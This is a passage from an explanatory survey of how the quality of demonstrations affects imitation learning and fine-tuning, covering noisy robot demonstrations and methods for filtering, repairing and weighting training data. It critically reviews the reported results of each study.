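A simulated task shows why the difference matters. A point had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and a program that could do this supplied ten demonstrations. In one version, random pushes moved the point after the program had chosen its action. In the other, the program's actions were noisy. Belkhale and colleagues matched the two versions so that the demonstrations covered the same range of situations. The table gives the learner's success rate, in per cent, in a test with mild pushes.

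| Size of disturbance | Random pushes | Noisy expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 | 79 |
| 0.02 | 98 | 79 |
| 0.03 | 99 | 83 |
| 0.04 | 99 | 88 |

After a push, the recorded action is still the right response to the point's new position, whereas a noisy expert's recorded actions are wrong, and ten demonstrations are too few for the errors to average out. With 1,000 demonstrations, the gap was smaller at every noise level. Adding pushes to the noisy expert's ten demonstrations brought the success rate back to about 98 per cent or more, so better coverage can make up for some noise.

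Too much variety in the demonstrations is harmful when data is scarce. In the nut task, the researchers used 200 demonstrations from a program and tested pushes of five increasing sizes. As the pushes grew, the success rate rose from 27 to 57 to 82 per cent, then fell to 54 and 48 per cent, probably because the two largest sizes spread the demonstrations too thinly over the possible situations.

The range of situations covered and the consistency of actions are harder to measure in human demonstrations. In the robomimic data, the single experienced operator covered the widest range of situations and produced the best robots, but among the three pairs of operators, the inexperienced pair covered the widest range and produced the worst. Belkhale and colleagues' measure of inconsistent actions did not predict the robots' performance much better. On the nut task, the inexperienced pair scored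 as the most consistent, although their robot succeeded only 2 per cent of the time. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the measure does not capture differences in overall strategy, such as where to grasp the nut. The training method matters as well, since the same hundred demonstrations had produced a success rate of 22 per cent in the original study. Later work has proposed other quality scores for robot data, mainly for choosing what to remove.

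### Fluent and deliberate demonstrations

A skilled operator isn't necessarily a good teacher. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher*, argue that fluent operators rush through the moments that decide success. If α is the share of a recording spent on the final alignment, such as lining up a cap with a pen, ordinary training minimises

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{transport}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{alignment}}$$

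In the pen-cap example, α is about 0.1, so nine tenths of the training weight goes to carrying the cap through the air, where small errors hardly matter.

The researchers tested six tasks on a real two-armed robot, with 100 demonstrations and 15 trials per task. For the deliberate demonstrations, operators moved normally until they were close to the target, then slowed down, made small corrections and occasionally approached off-centre before recovering. In another condition, the researchers kept the fluent recordings but gave more weight to frames near the decisive moments. The table shows the robot's success rate in per cent.

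| Task | Fluent | Fluent, reweighted | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Stack Lego blocks | 86.7 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Insert flowers | 66.7 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| Insert pen cap | 40.0 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| Put coin into safe | 13.3 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| Open lock | 0.0 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Average | 50.0 | 56.7 | 64.4 |

The gain from 50.0 to 64.4 per cent is 13 more successes in 90 trials, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The exact figures are doubtful, because other tables in the paper give 44.4 and 56.7 per cent for what appears to be the same comparison. An illustration of the pen-cap task gives 35 and 75 per cent, which are impossible with 15 trials. Still, deliberate demonstrations led to higher success rates in every version. They also raised success on the two hardest tasks from 10.0 to 36.7 per cent with π0.5, a robot model from another group.

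It is less clear why the deliberate recordings helped. They contain more frames of alignment, about 95 per demonstration against 22 in the fluent ones. Reweighting the fluent recordings so that those 22 frames counted as much as 88 achieved less than half the gain. Liu and colleagues attribute the rest to coverage, since repeating old frames cannot show the robot how to recover from a new position. But their operators slowed down and added recoveries at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The researchers also changed the learner so that it predicts how the scene is about to move. Trained on fluent recordings alone, this version reached 62.2 per cent, so those recordings apparently already contained much of what the robot needed, and the original learner had failed to use it.

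Slower demonstrations have drawbacks: *DemoSpeedup* (2025) treats slow human operators as the main reason robots trained by imitation move slowly. Standing still can be worse, as in a robotics competition entry described in *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026). The expert was a program that held a peg in its hole for 10 to 15 steps before letting go. One network trained on its demonstrations typically held the peg until time ran out, and scored 0 out of 240. During the pause, nearly every frame shows the same scene paired with the action "stay still". The learner planned only eight steps ahead, so a plan made early in the pause may not include the release. An operator who wants to be deliberate should therefore make slow corrections rather than wait.

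### Patterns in human error

Researchers often simulate unskilled demonstrators by adding random noise to an expert's actions. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*, checked this method against recordings of 40 passers-by in a university building. After up to three minutes of practice, each person used a game controller to make a robot arm pick up a jar and pour a topping onto ice cream. Each person had one attempt, and 33 succeeded.

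Robot experts replayed the recordings and labelled four kinds of unproductive behaviour: exploring the controls, mistakes, pauses, and back-and-forth movements to line up with a target. Together these took up about 48 per cent of the recorded time. Earlier researchers had often assumed that imperfect behaviour makes up only a small part of a demonstration.

Of the aligning movements, 73 per cent started and ended within 10 centimetres of a jar or the cup, which partly follows from defining aligning as approaching a target. Fang and colleagues also report that 59 per cent of mistakes happened within four seconds of a change from one part of the task to the next, but it is unclear how they measured this. If they counted four seconds on either side of six changes, the windows cover up to 48 seconds of an average 84-second demonstration, and about 57 per cent of mistakes would fall within them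 by chance. If each window was four seconds wide in total, as a caption suggests, the figure expected by chance is about 29 per cent, and mistakes did cluster around the changes.

The controller's influence is clearer. Participants used only one button or joystick for 75 per cent of the time that the arm was moving. This habit comes from the equipment, so recruiting more people with the same controller would not average it out.

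Some apparent errors had a purpose. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), the study that collected the recordings, reports that 14 participants shook the jar slightly to test their grip, and 17 poured out a little topping to check their aim. A learner can copy the shake without learning to tighten the grip when the jar slips. The aligning movements closely resemble the corrections that Liu and colleagues asked their operators to make. A developer who smooths out every inefficient movement could therefore remove some of the most useful parts of a demonstration.

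People can learn to demonstrate better. In two experiments with 30 and 36 participants, Sena and Howard (*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, 2019) found that evaluation and feedback improved teaching efficiency by about 169 to 180 per cent over unguided teaching.

### Recording recoveries on purpose

A good operator seldom makes mistakes, so their demonstrations seldom show a robot how to recover from its own. In DAgger, the expert labels the situations that the learner reaches, which is awkward for people. A common alternative is to let the robot act while a person watches and takes over when necessary. *I3L* (2026) tested this with three operators of varying experience, who each supervised three rounds of 25 attempts at hanging up a mug. The cumulative share of time spent intervening fell from 16.1 to 11.8 per cent for one operator, from 34.6 to 19.9 per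 cent for another and from 16.4 to 14.7 per cent for the third. The operators decided when to step in, though, so the figures depend on their patience as well as on the robot's skill.

Such corrections have to be consistent with the original demonstrations. In the competition entry, the corrections at first raised the gripper two centimetres, while the ordinary demonstrations moved it straight down. The robot learned both, and in 48 of 83 failures it hovered in between.

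Another approach, *DART* (2017), adds noise to the expert's movements during a demonstration, so that the expert has to show how to recover. It adjusts the noise to resemble the trained robot's errors. In a simulated humanoid task, this reduced the expert's reward by only 5 per cent, while the policies that DAgger ran to collect data earned 80 per cent less than the expert. This advantage is important on a real robot, which can break things while it learns. The researchers also used DART with people teaching a Toyota robot to grasp objects in clutter.

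Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that, for adding noise during demonstrations to work, the robot must carry out the expert's action plus noise while the recording contains only the expert's action. The noise then acts like random pushes on the robot rather than errors by the expert. In their tests on a simulated running robot, training on the noisy actions severely harmed performance at a noise level where training on the clean ones improved it.

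Even with clean labels, imitating only the disturbed runs can fail. If random pushes act on all of a robot's many joints at once, they almost never cancel out, so the recordings surround the undisturbed path without following it. The learner then has to guess what the expert does on that path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues construct two experts that could be told apart from a single undisturbed run but that, with high probability, look the same in disturbed runs. The resulting error has a floor that more disturbed runs do not remove. This floor is proportional to the fourth power of the noise, so doubling the noise raises it sixteenfold.

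Mixing in undisturbed runs removes this floor. With half of each, they prove that

$$\text{error in use}\;\lesssim\;\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times\text{error on the demonstrations}$$

Here σ is the size of the noise, and the symbol omits constants that depend on the robot and the expert. Larger noise now helps, up to a limit set by how smoothly the robot and the expert respond to small changes. The proof assumes the expert can recover from small pushes, but an inexperienced operator may not be able to. The experiments used trained networks as experts, and the exact share of undisturbed runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

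### From robots to language models

Compounding error can be worse for robots. If every deviation grows by 5 per cent per step, an error of one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps. Foster, Block and Misra's reassuring theorem about clean experts is little help here, because it depends on the chance that the learner departs from the expert at all. A robot arm meant to move 10 millimetres will always be slightly off, whereas a language model can choose exactly the expert's word. Max Simchowitz and others proved that errors in continuous movement can grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the expert is clean, and Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, including Simchowitz, build on those proofs.

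Language models also have advantages that the robots in the older studies lacked. They can use everything written so far, like the version of behaviour cloning that gained from inexperienced operators' demonstrations. Their pretraining also covers many more situations than a few hundred demonstrations could. Mixed skill among writers may therefore do less damage than the results of plain cloning on robomimic suggest, at least when the weaker writers are only clumsy. The robot experiments are weak evidence about writers who confidently give wrong answers, because even the inexperienced operators were pursuing the right goal.

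The finding about fluent experts probably applies better to language models. SFT gives every word of an answer equal weight, and a polished solution leaves out the false starts and checks that a learner may need. This fits the earlier result that training on short worked solutions made a model worse at mathematics, while training on long traces with self-correction made it better.

Developers could also adapt the idea of disturbing the expert by inserting a mistake into a half-finished solution and asking the expert to continue. By analogy with the clean labels, they should train the model on the correction and on ordinary solutions, but not on the inserted mistake. However, a random push takes no effort to produce, while someone has to think of a realistic mistake in an argument. The proofs also assume that small disturbances have small effects, but a single wrong word such as "not" can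 reverse the meaning of an answer.

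## Removing or repairing bad demonstrations

Developers often can't improve demonstrations by retraining the demonstrators, because the demonstrations already exist in a pool of thousands or millions that nobody has read in full. Instead, they usually score every demonstration and discard those with low scores before training. Several well-known scoring methods have done no better than choosing demonstrations at random.

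### Asking another model to judge

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, filtered the 52,002 demonstrations used to train Stanford's Alpaca model. An older OpenAI model had written the answers, and they had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 demonstrations (about 18 per cent) that scored at least 4.5 and fine-tuned Llama on them with Stanford's original settings.

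GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to Alpaca's on all four sets of test questions. Judge models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts and also favoured the one trained on filtered data, with 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. Models trained on the filtered data also beat models trained on 9,000 random demonstrations from the same pool, so the gain didn't come just from using less data.

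Compared with training on the full dataset, filtering raised scores by less than one point on three standard benchmarks and lowered them by about two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Filtering cut the cost of training the 7-billion-parameter model from about $27 to $5, not counting the 52,002 requests to ChatGPT. The method depends on the judge recognising bad answers. A judge that shares the common misconception about nosebleeds would mark down the nurse's correct advice, and different models often choose the same wrong answer. In this experiment OpenAI models wrote the demonstrations, filtered them and graded most of the results, so good grades could reflect the models' shared preferences rather than better answers. The human comparison makes that less likely, but Chen and colleagues warn that strong models write eloquent wrong answers that people find hard to spot.

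### Combining quality, complexity and variety

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, found that ChatGPT gives most demonstrations similar scores when it rates them one at a time. Their method, Deita, has it compare versions of the same demonstration:

1. ChatGPT rewrites each of 2,000 prompts five times, making it more complex each time, then ranks and scores all six versions together.
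2. It does the same with the answers, improving them five times.
3. Two 7-billion-parameter models learn to predict these complexity and quality scores, and rate the whole pool.
4. The developer multiplies the two scores and sorts the pool by the result.
5. Going down the list, the developer keeps each demonstration unless it closely resembles one already kept, and stops when the set is large enough.

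(The paper calls the measure in the last step a distance, but the rule favours variety only if it is a similarity.)

The table shows how a 13-billion-parameter Llama scored on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10. Every training set had 6,000 demonstrations.

| Selection | From all 300,000 | From a subset of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | – |
| ChatGPT accuracy scores, as in AlpaGasus | – | 5.61 |
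| Deita's quality score alone | 6.19 | 5.85 |
| Deita's complexity score alone | 6.27 | 5.73 |
| Complete Deita method | 6.46 | – |

AlpaGasus-style scoring did worse than random selection. Liu and colleagues could afford to have ChatGPT rate only 50,000 demonstrations, though, and Deita's own scores were no better than random on that subset. Much of Deita's advantage seems to come from cheap scoring, which lets a developer select the best 2 per cent of a large pool instead of the best 12 per cent of a small one.

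In a second, lower-quality pool, Deita's quality score raised the result from 4.93 to 5.67, but selecting the longest answers gave 5.65. Long answers may teach more, or the filter and GPT-4 may both score longer answers higher. ChatGPT was instructed to improve answers by making them more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed, but the instructions did not mention correctness. A detailed but wrong explanation of why to tilt your head back could therefore outscore the nurse's single correct sentence.

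### Estimating each demonstration's influence

A judge rates how good a demonstration looks. Influence functions instead estimate how much it helps a particular model, using a set of trusted examples of the desired behaviour. *ZOIF* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$I(z,z')=-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,z)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,z')$$

Here z is a demonstration, z′ a trusted example, ℓ the loss, and H a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. The result estimates how the loss on z′ changes when z gets slightly more weight in training, so negative values are good. For a model with one parameter, a curvature of 4 and a gradient of 3 on the trusted example, a demonstration with a gradient of 2 has an influence of −1.5 and is worth keeping. One with a gradient of −1 has an influence of +0.75, so giving it more weight increases the estimated loss on the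 trusted example.

*Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) describes a version for mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned a model on reasoning demonstrations and identified the test problems it newly solved and those it could no longer solve. They then estimated how much each demonstration had contributed to either change. This can reveal a demonstration that looks excellent but makes the model worse at something it could already do.

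The formula assumes that the model has already converged on the reference data, so that its average gradient there is close to zero. Developers can approximate this with a preliminary round of training. *ZOIF* skips that round to save money, which makes its estimate rougher. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) used it when selecting 13,534 demonstrations from a pool of about 270,000. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama for four passes on 13,534 demonstrations chosen at random. They then computed gradients for the pool and made a separate selection for each target task.

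A small model could learn to predict influence with less compute. Training it would still require examples scored with the original model, as *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out, and which demonstrations help may change during training. The choice of trusted examples also limits the estimate. If none of them concerns chest pain, the estimate can't directly measure the value of a demonstration about it.

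### Scoring robot recordings

For robots, a program can score the movement itself. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, set out to remove the jerky recordings that inexperienced users produce. They use a Fourier transform to split the gripper's path into slow and fast oscillations, then add up the power:

$$W=\sum_{\Omega}\sum_{d=1}^{3}|X_d(\Omega)|^2$$

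X_d(Ω) is the strength of the oscillation at frequency Ω in direction d, and a low W is supposed to mean a smooth recording. The researchers compared W with DemInf, which uses the statistical dependence between situations and actions, and CUPID, which runs a trained robot and estimates each recording's influence on its performance. Each filter removed half the recordings. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the can and nut tasks and over two kinds of sensor input. Layman2 is a dataset from 15 non-expert users.

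| Filter | robomimic | Layman2 | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 25.3 | – |
| Known quality labels | 93.3 | 50.0 | – |
| DemInf | 94.0 | 48.3 | 300 minutes |
| CUPID | 87.8 | 18.8 | 360 minutes |
| W | 93.5 | 55.0 | 10 seconds |

Filtering helped far more with the novices' recordings. CUPID did worse than no filter on both datasets. This is a poor result for influence estimates, although a rival team ran the method.

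Sojib and colleagues also asked five older adults to show a robot how to open a microwave. Fine-tuning on the 60 per cent of each person's recordings with the lowest W raised the success rate from 15 to 38 per cent over 100 trials. They did not compare this with fine-tuning on a random 60 per cent.

W probably does not measure smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the power over all frequencies equals the number of time steps multiplied by the sum of the squared positions, so playing the frames in random order would make the movement much jerkier but leave W unchanged. Unless the researchers' program includes a step that the formula omits, W mostly reflects how long a recording lasts and where the gripper is. W could still be useful, since weaker operators tend to take longer. The researchers compared W with path length and jerk, but comparing it with duration would be more informative.

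The score W ignores whether the task succeeded, so a quick throw that misses the bin could score well. It would also penalise the slow corrections that helped robots learn to fit pen caps and open locks. Several other filters for robot demonstrations assume that most recordings are good, which Sojib and colleagues consider an unsafe assumption when novices give the demonstrations.

### How much filtering helps

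*ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open 7-billion-parameter model from China, describes one of the largest recent tests. The developers fine-tuned the same base model on three versions of one pool of examples. The minimally processed version had its formats fixed and structural faults removed. The more broadly filtered version also left out examples marked for review or deletion, and the strictly filtered version kept only examples that passed the toughest checks of quality, style and capability.

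| | Minimal | Broader | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 2.08 million | 1.833 million | 1.145 million |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.64 | 71.20 | 71.94 |
| MATH-500 | 74.12 | 77.63 | 75.43 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 58.49 | 65.08 | 68.59 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.63 | 70.60 | 71.50 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 73.78 | 65.00 | 67.56 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 55.03 | 58.36 | 57.94 |
| Average | 67.78 | 67.98 | 68.83 |

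Strict filtering used 44.9 per cent fewer examples than minimal processing and raised the average by about one point. The developers conclude that quality matters more than volume, but the gain depends entirely on BBH. Without BBH, the average falls from 69.6 with minimal processing to 68.9 with strict filtering. Three of the six scores fell, with the largest drop on HumanEval+ (6.2 points, or about ten problems). The ablation is good evidence that nearly half of this pool was dispensable, but weak evidence that the filter removed the right examples. It has no random subset of 1.145 million examples for comparison, so it can't show whether the checks or the smaller dataset caused the changes.

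Random selection often matches or beats methods that score examples. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five scores that rank examples by difficulty and found random selection consistently competitive and often the best. Performance levelled off by the time a model had trained on half of the data. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that many proposed methods do worse than random selection when the pool contains millions of examples, although one method that compares models' internal representations of examples did better.

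Filters also change what a model is good at. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10 per cent of the data beat models trained on the full dataset in nearly every evaluation. Models trained on data selected by Deita did better on BBH than those trained on data selected by IFD, a difficulty score, but worse on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chatbot answers. A developer who picks a filter by its result on one benchmark may get a model that is better at some tasks and worse at others.

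A small model can provide a good filter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, had DeepSeek-V3 rate worked solutions on five qualities, including logic and factual accuracy. They then trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen3-1.7B, a model hundreds of times smaller, to predict whether each rating was high. These classifiers did far better than prompting the small model for ratings.

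The researchers ranked solutions by the number of qualities rated high, then trained a student model on the top 10 per cent, top 20 per cent and so on. The small filter worked about as well as DeepSeek-V3, and both mostly beat random selection, with some exceptions at medium training-set sizes. Performance rose at first, fell as worse solutions entered the training set, then recovered as the set grew. This suggests filtering matters most when a developer can train on only a small part of the pool. But the classifiers learn to reproduce DeepSeek-V3's ratings, so they inherit any bias in those ratings.

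### What simple measurements can predict

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, asked whether anything as elaborate as a judge is necessary. They tested four measurements:

- the length of the whole demonstration
- the ratio of answer length to prompt length
- how rare the answer's words are
- how similar in meaning the prompt and answer are

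For each measure, the researchers sorted two datasets from low to high and split them into thirds with equal numbers of tokens. They trained two models on each third, for a total of 48 runs.

The length ratio most reliably indicated how well a model would learn to predict unseen answers. Similarity in meaning between prompt and answer looked useful on one dataset, but on the other the middle third of examples by similarity did best. That third also contained 49 per cent of the examples with the highest length ratios, and it lost its lead when the researchers removed those examples and sorted the rest again. Removing the examples with the most similar prompts and answers barely changed the results for the length ratio.

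This happens because models learn mainly from the answer, so a 100-token prompt with a 300-token answer offers three times as much to learn from as a 300-token prompt with a 100-token answer. The result is useful for planning a training budget, but none of the four measurements shows whether an answer is correct. The runs also used one random seed and a tenth of the data, and the differences were much less clear in the grades a judge model gave the answers. Necula and colleagues advise against using any single measurement as a universal filter, because it could discard short answers that are correct and useful.

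### Losing the hard cases

A filter can make the average demonstration more accurate and still make the dataset worse. Suppose a first-aid dataset has 800 demonstrations about routine problems and 200 about emergencies. Writers find the emergencies harder, and the judge model tends to give unusual answers lower scores.

| | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
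| Routine | 720 | 80 | 650 | 20 |
| Emergencies | 80 | 120 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 665 | 35 |

The filter raises correctness from 80 to 95 per cent. It also removes 170 of the 200 emergencies, including 65 of the 80 correct answers about them. Suppose a learner trained on the filtered set is right on 97 per cent of routine questions, but defaults to home remedies in emergencies and is right only 20 per cent of the time. If a fifth of users' questions are emergencies, its overall accuracy is about 82 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a learner that copied the original answers. But its accuracy in emergencies is only 20 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the learner that copied the original answers.

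Chen and colleagues found that AlpaGasus was no better than Alpaca at writing code. They blame an imbalance in their filter, which removed 88 per cent of the coding demonstrations but 82 per cent of demonstrations overall. But a filter that removed the same share of every kind of demonstration would have left only about 127 of the 718 coding examples, where theirs left 85. Most of the loss came from the size of the overall cut, so a developer who wants to protect a rare skill may need to keep more than a proportional share of its examples.

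Setting a separate threshold for each subject would help in the first-aid example, provided someone has labelled the subjects. But it can't make up for a shortage of good answers, because even a perfect judge would find only 80 correct answers about emergencies.

### Checking the set as a whole

Most filters score demonstrations one at a time. A thousand polite, accurate answers can each pass such a filter but together teach a model never to disagree with a user. Checking single examples also can't detect the dilution effect, in which clean demonstrations help a hidden fault spread.

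Dou and Yang (2026), in *MOSAIC*, tried choosing the mixture instead. They divided a budget of one million tokens among demonstrations of resisting harmful requests, answering harmless ones that sound risky, and following precise instructions. In each of five rounds, they trained a fresh copy of the same Llama model and sorted its failures by type, and an AI agent used the results to propose the next mixture. The search took about 2.2 hours on four processors. The table compares results for the final mixture and a random one, in per cent.

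| Model | Successful attacks (Crescendo test) | Harmless requests refused (PHTest) | Instructions followed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.0 | 11.0 | 74.7 |
| Random mixture | 17.0 | 36.3 | 47.3 |
| Searched mixture | 63.0 | 9.3 | 78.2 |

The random mixture made the model refuse far too much, though its examples came from the same pool. The searched mixture avoided this but gave much weaker protection against attacks. Dou and Yang also found that scores varied between rounds that used the same split across the three sources. They attribute this to which examples were chosen from each source, but they ran each mixture only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

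### Repair instead of removal

The questions behind the 120 wrong answers about emergencies are good. Deleting the examples would lose those questions, whereas asking the nurse to rewrite the answers would keep them and more than double the number of correct answers.

*ZGCM-1* used teacher models to repair reasoning examples for a training stage before SFT. The pipeline accepted 34.7 million examples after rule-based cleaning. Another 201,000 had valuable questions but poor reasoning, so teacher models rewrote the reasoning, and the examples had to pass further checks before returning to the pool. Rewriting requires a teacher that can answer the question, and it replaces the original writer's mistakes with any the teacher makes.

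Robot recordings can be repaired without a teacher if most of them are clean. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, treat each moment of a recording as a situation paired with an action, either of which may be corrupt. Their method has four steps:

1. Autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, learn the typical patterns in situations and in actions.
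2. An outlier test compares each compressed sample with its neighbours. The more typical half of the situations count as clean, and so does the more typical half of the actions.
3. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, train on the pairs in which both parts count as clean. One learns to restore a situation from its action, and another an action from its situation.
4. These models repair pairs with one suspect part, unless the estimated noise is small enough to ignore. The method discards pairs with two suspect parts.

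The researchers tested this on simulated robots, adding random noise to 20 per cent of situations and, independently, 20 per cent of actions. Repair raised the success rate of behaviour cloning from 44 to 91 per cent on picking up an object and from 68 to 80 per cent on a pushing task. On rotating a block in a robot hand, with 40 per cent noise, the success rate rose only from 46 to 52 per cent.

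The results depend heavily on how much of the data the method treats as reliable. On the picking task, success was 54 per cent with 90 per cent of the samples treated as reliable, 91 per cent with half, and 3 per cent with 30 per cent. Setting the share too high trains the repair models on noise, while setting it too low leaves few clean pairs to learn from. At 30 per cent, the method also throws away half of the data. Someone who doesn't know how noisy the recordings are would have to find the right share by running the robot.

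The noise in these tests was also unusually easy to repair. The researchers added it after the expert had acted, so a corrupted action no longer fitted its situation and, unlike a real mistake, did not affect the rest of the recording.

A shared misconception would defeat the method, because an outlier test treats common demonstrations as good ones. An equivalent method for text would flag the nurse's nosebleed answer as an anomaly and "repair" it to match the volunteers' answers.

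## Giving demonstrations different weights

Filtering forces a yes-or-no decision on every demonstration. A developer who only half trusts a writer can instead keep everything the writer produced and let it count for less. The weighted loss is

$$L_w(\theta)=-\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where w_i is the weight of demonstration i. Equal weights give ordinary SFT, and weights of zero and one give filtering.

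Suppose two experts answer the same questions equally often. One is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. At temperature one, a learner that copies both exactly is right 70 per cent of the time. If the better expert's answers count three times as much, the learner's accuracy rises to 80 per cent. Dropping the weaker expert raises it to 90 per cent, but then the learner has no demonstrations for any situation that only the weaker expert covers.

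Weights avoid that loss because they matter only where experts disagree. In a situation that only the weaker expert covers, a perfect learner copies that expert, however small the weight. Suppose both experts cover 80 per cent of situations, only the weaker one covers the rest, and the learner is never right without a demonstration. The learner is then right 72 per cent of the time if the weaker expert is dropped, 74 per cent with three-to-one weights in favour of the stronger expert, and 79 per cent with nine-to-one weights.

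A real network falls short of this ideal. It trains for a limited number of steps, and tiny weights produce tiny updates, so it may hardly learn those situations. Uneven weights also waste data. By a standard estimate, a weighted set is equivalent to (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations from each of two experts, three-to-one weights reduce the 200 demonstrations to the equivalent of 160, and nine-to-one weights to about 122.

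### Estimating each expert's skill

A developer who doesn't know how good the experts are can try to infer it from their demonstrations. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this with a method called ILEED, which needs to know only who gave each demonstration. It assumes that expert i sometimes follows a good policy π* and otherwise picks at random among the |A| possible actions:

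$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

The term ρ_i(s) is expert i's skill in situation s, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy and the skill estimates together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Experts whose choices fit a common pattern get high skill estimates, and those whose choices look random get low ones.

Differentiating the logarithm of this formula shows the weight that each action receives:

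$$w=\frac{\rho_i\,\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\rho_i\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+(1-\rho_i)/|A|}$$

An action's weight is the estimated probability that the expert was following the good policy when taking it. If there are ten possible actions and the current policy gives one of them a probability of 0.5, that action has a weight of 0.98 when the expert's skill is 0.9, and 0.36 when it is 0.1.

In a simulated obstacle-avoidance game, one near-perfect expert and nine who acted almost entirely at random supplied the demonstrations. Behaviour cloning scored 0.18 out of 1, and ILEED scored 0.91. Part of that gap doesn't come from telling experts apart, because behaviour cloning scored only 0.63 against ILEED's 0.94 when all ten experts were near-perfect. The simulated experts also made exactly the kind of mistakes that ILEED assumes.

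ILEED gained less on human demonstrations. Beliaev and colleagues tested it on robomimic recordings of six operators fitting a nut onto a rod, grouped in seven ways. Average success was 66.4 per cent with ILEED and 61.6 per cent with behaviour cloning with memory. The gain was about 7 to 8 percentage points for pairs of operators with the same skill rating, 3 to 4 points when two of these pairs were combined, and zero for all six operators together. If ILEED worked by picking out the better operators, one would expect larger gains when skill levels were mixed.

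The skill estimates can themselves be informative. ILEED correctly ranked five rating bands of chess players from their endgame moves, though it barely separated the top two. It can also estimate skill separately for each situation. In one test, three experts were each perfect at a different task and acted correctly only 10 per cent of the time on the other two. ILEED scored 0.80, against 0.58 for the best expert. When all three experts were perfect at every task, it scored 0.89 against their 0.94, a small loss from modelling differences in skill that didn't exist.

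Random mistakes are the easy case. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow experts to share a bad habit. In their model, every expert's recorded actions are a mixture of the same good behaviour G and the same bad behaviour B:

$$d_i(s,a)=\alpha_i\,G(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,B(s,a)$$

Experts differ only in the share α_i, and at least two of them must have different shares. Some actions must also be unmistakably good and others unmistakably bad.

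Their method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict which expert recorded each action. Suppose two experts supply equal amounts of data, and 80 per cent of the first expert's actions are good but only 20 per cent of the second's. The first expert then supplies 80 per cent of all the good actions and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Predicting which expert recorded an action therefore reveals which actions belong together, without quality labels. LEOS-IL alternates between scoring actions and re-estimating each expert's share of good actions. The learner then practises in a simulator with the scores as its reward, while the scoring model continues to train.

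The researchers tested two ranges of skill on simulated robots, with six experts who each supplied 5,000 actions. Between 10 and 90 per cent of an expert's actions were good in the wide range, and between 5 and 15 per cent in the low range. The table shows the reward each learner earned. The last column is for a learner trained with another method on only the good actions.

| Robot and range | Behaviour cloning | ILEED | Best rival that also practises | LEOS-IL | Good actions only |
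|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, wide | 1,342 | 1,428 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah, wide | 2,318 | 1,526 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer, wide | 21 | 17 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d, wide | 308 | 440 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant, low | 1,473 | 1,377 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah, low | 3,754 | 3,768 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer, low | 28 | 34 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
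| Walker2d, low | 437 | 605 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

ILEED was little better than behaviour cloning here, and sometimes worse. The bad actions came from a half-trained policy, so they followed a pattern, which ILEED's model doesn't allow for.

LEOS-IL did very well, but the test suited it. The researchers built the data to match the method's mixture model. They also set the number of actions it treated as good to match the true average share, which a developer with real data wouldn't know. In the low range, between 21 and 57 per cent of the actions it first labelled good were bad. Practice in the simulator cut this to 12 per cent or less, but no simulator exists for most of what people ask a language model.

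### Skilled minorities and unskilled majorities

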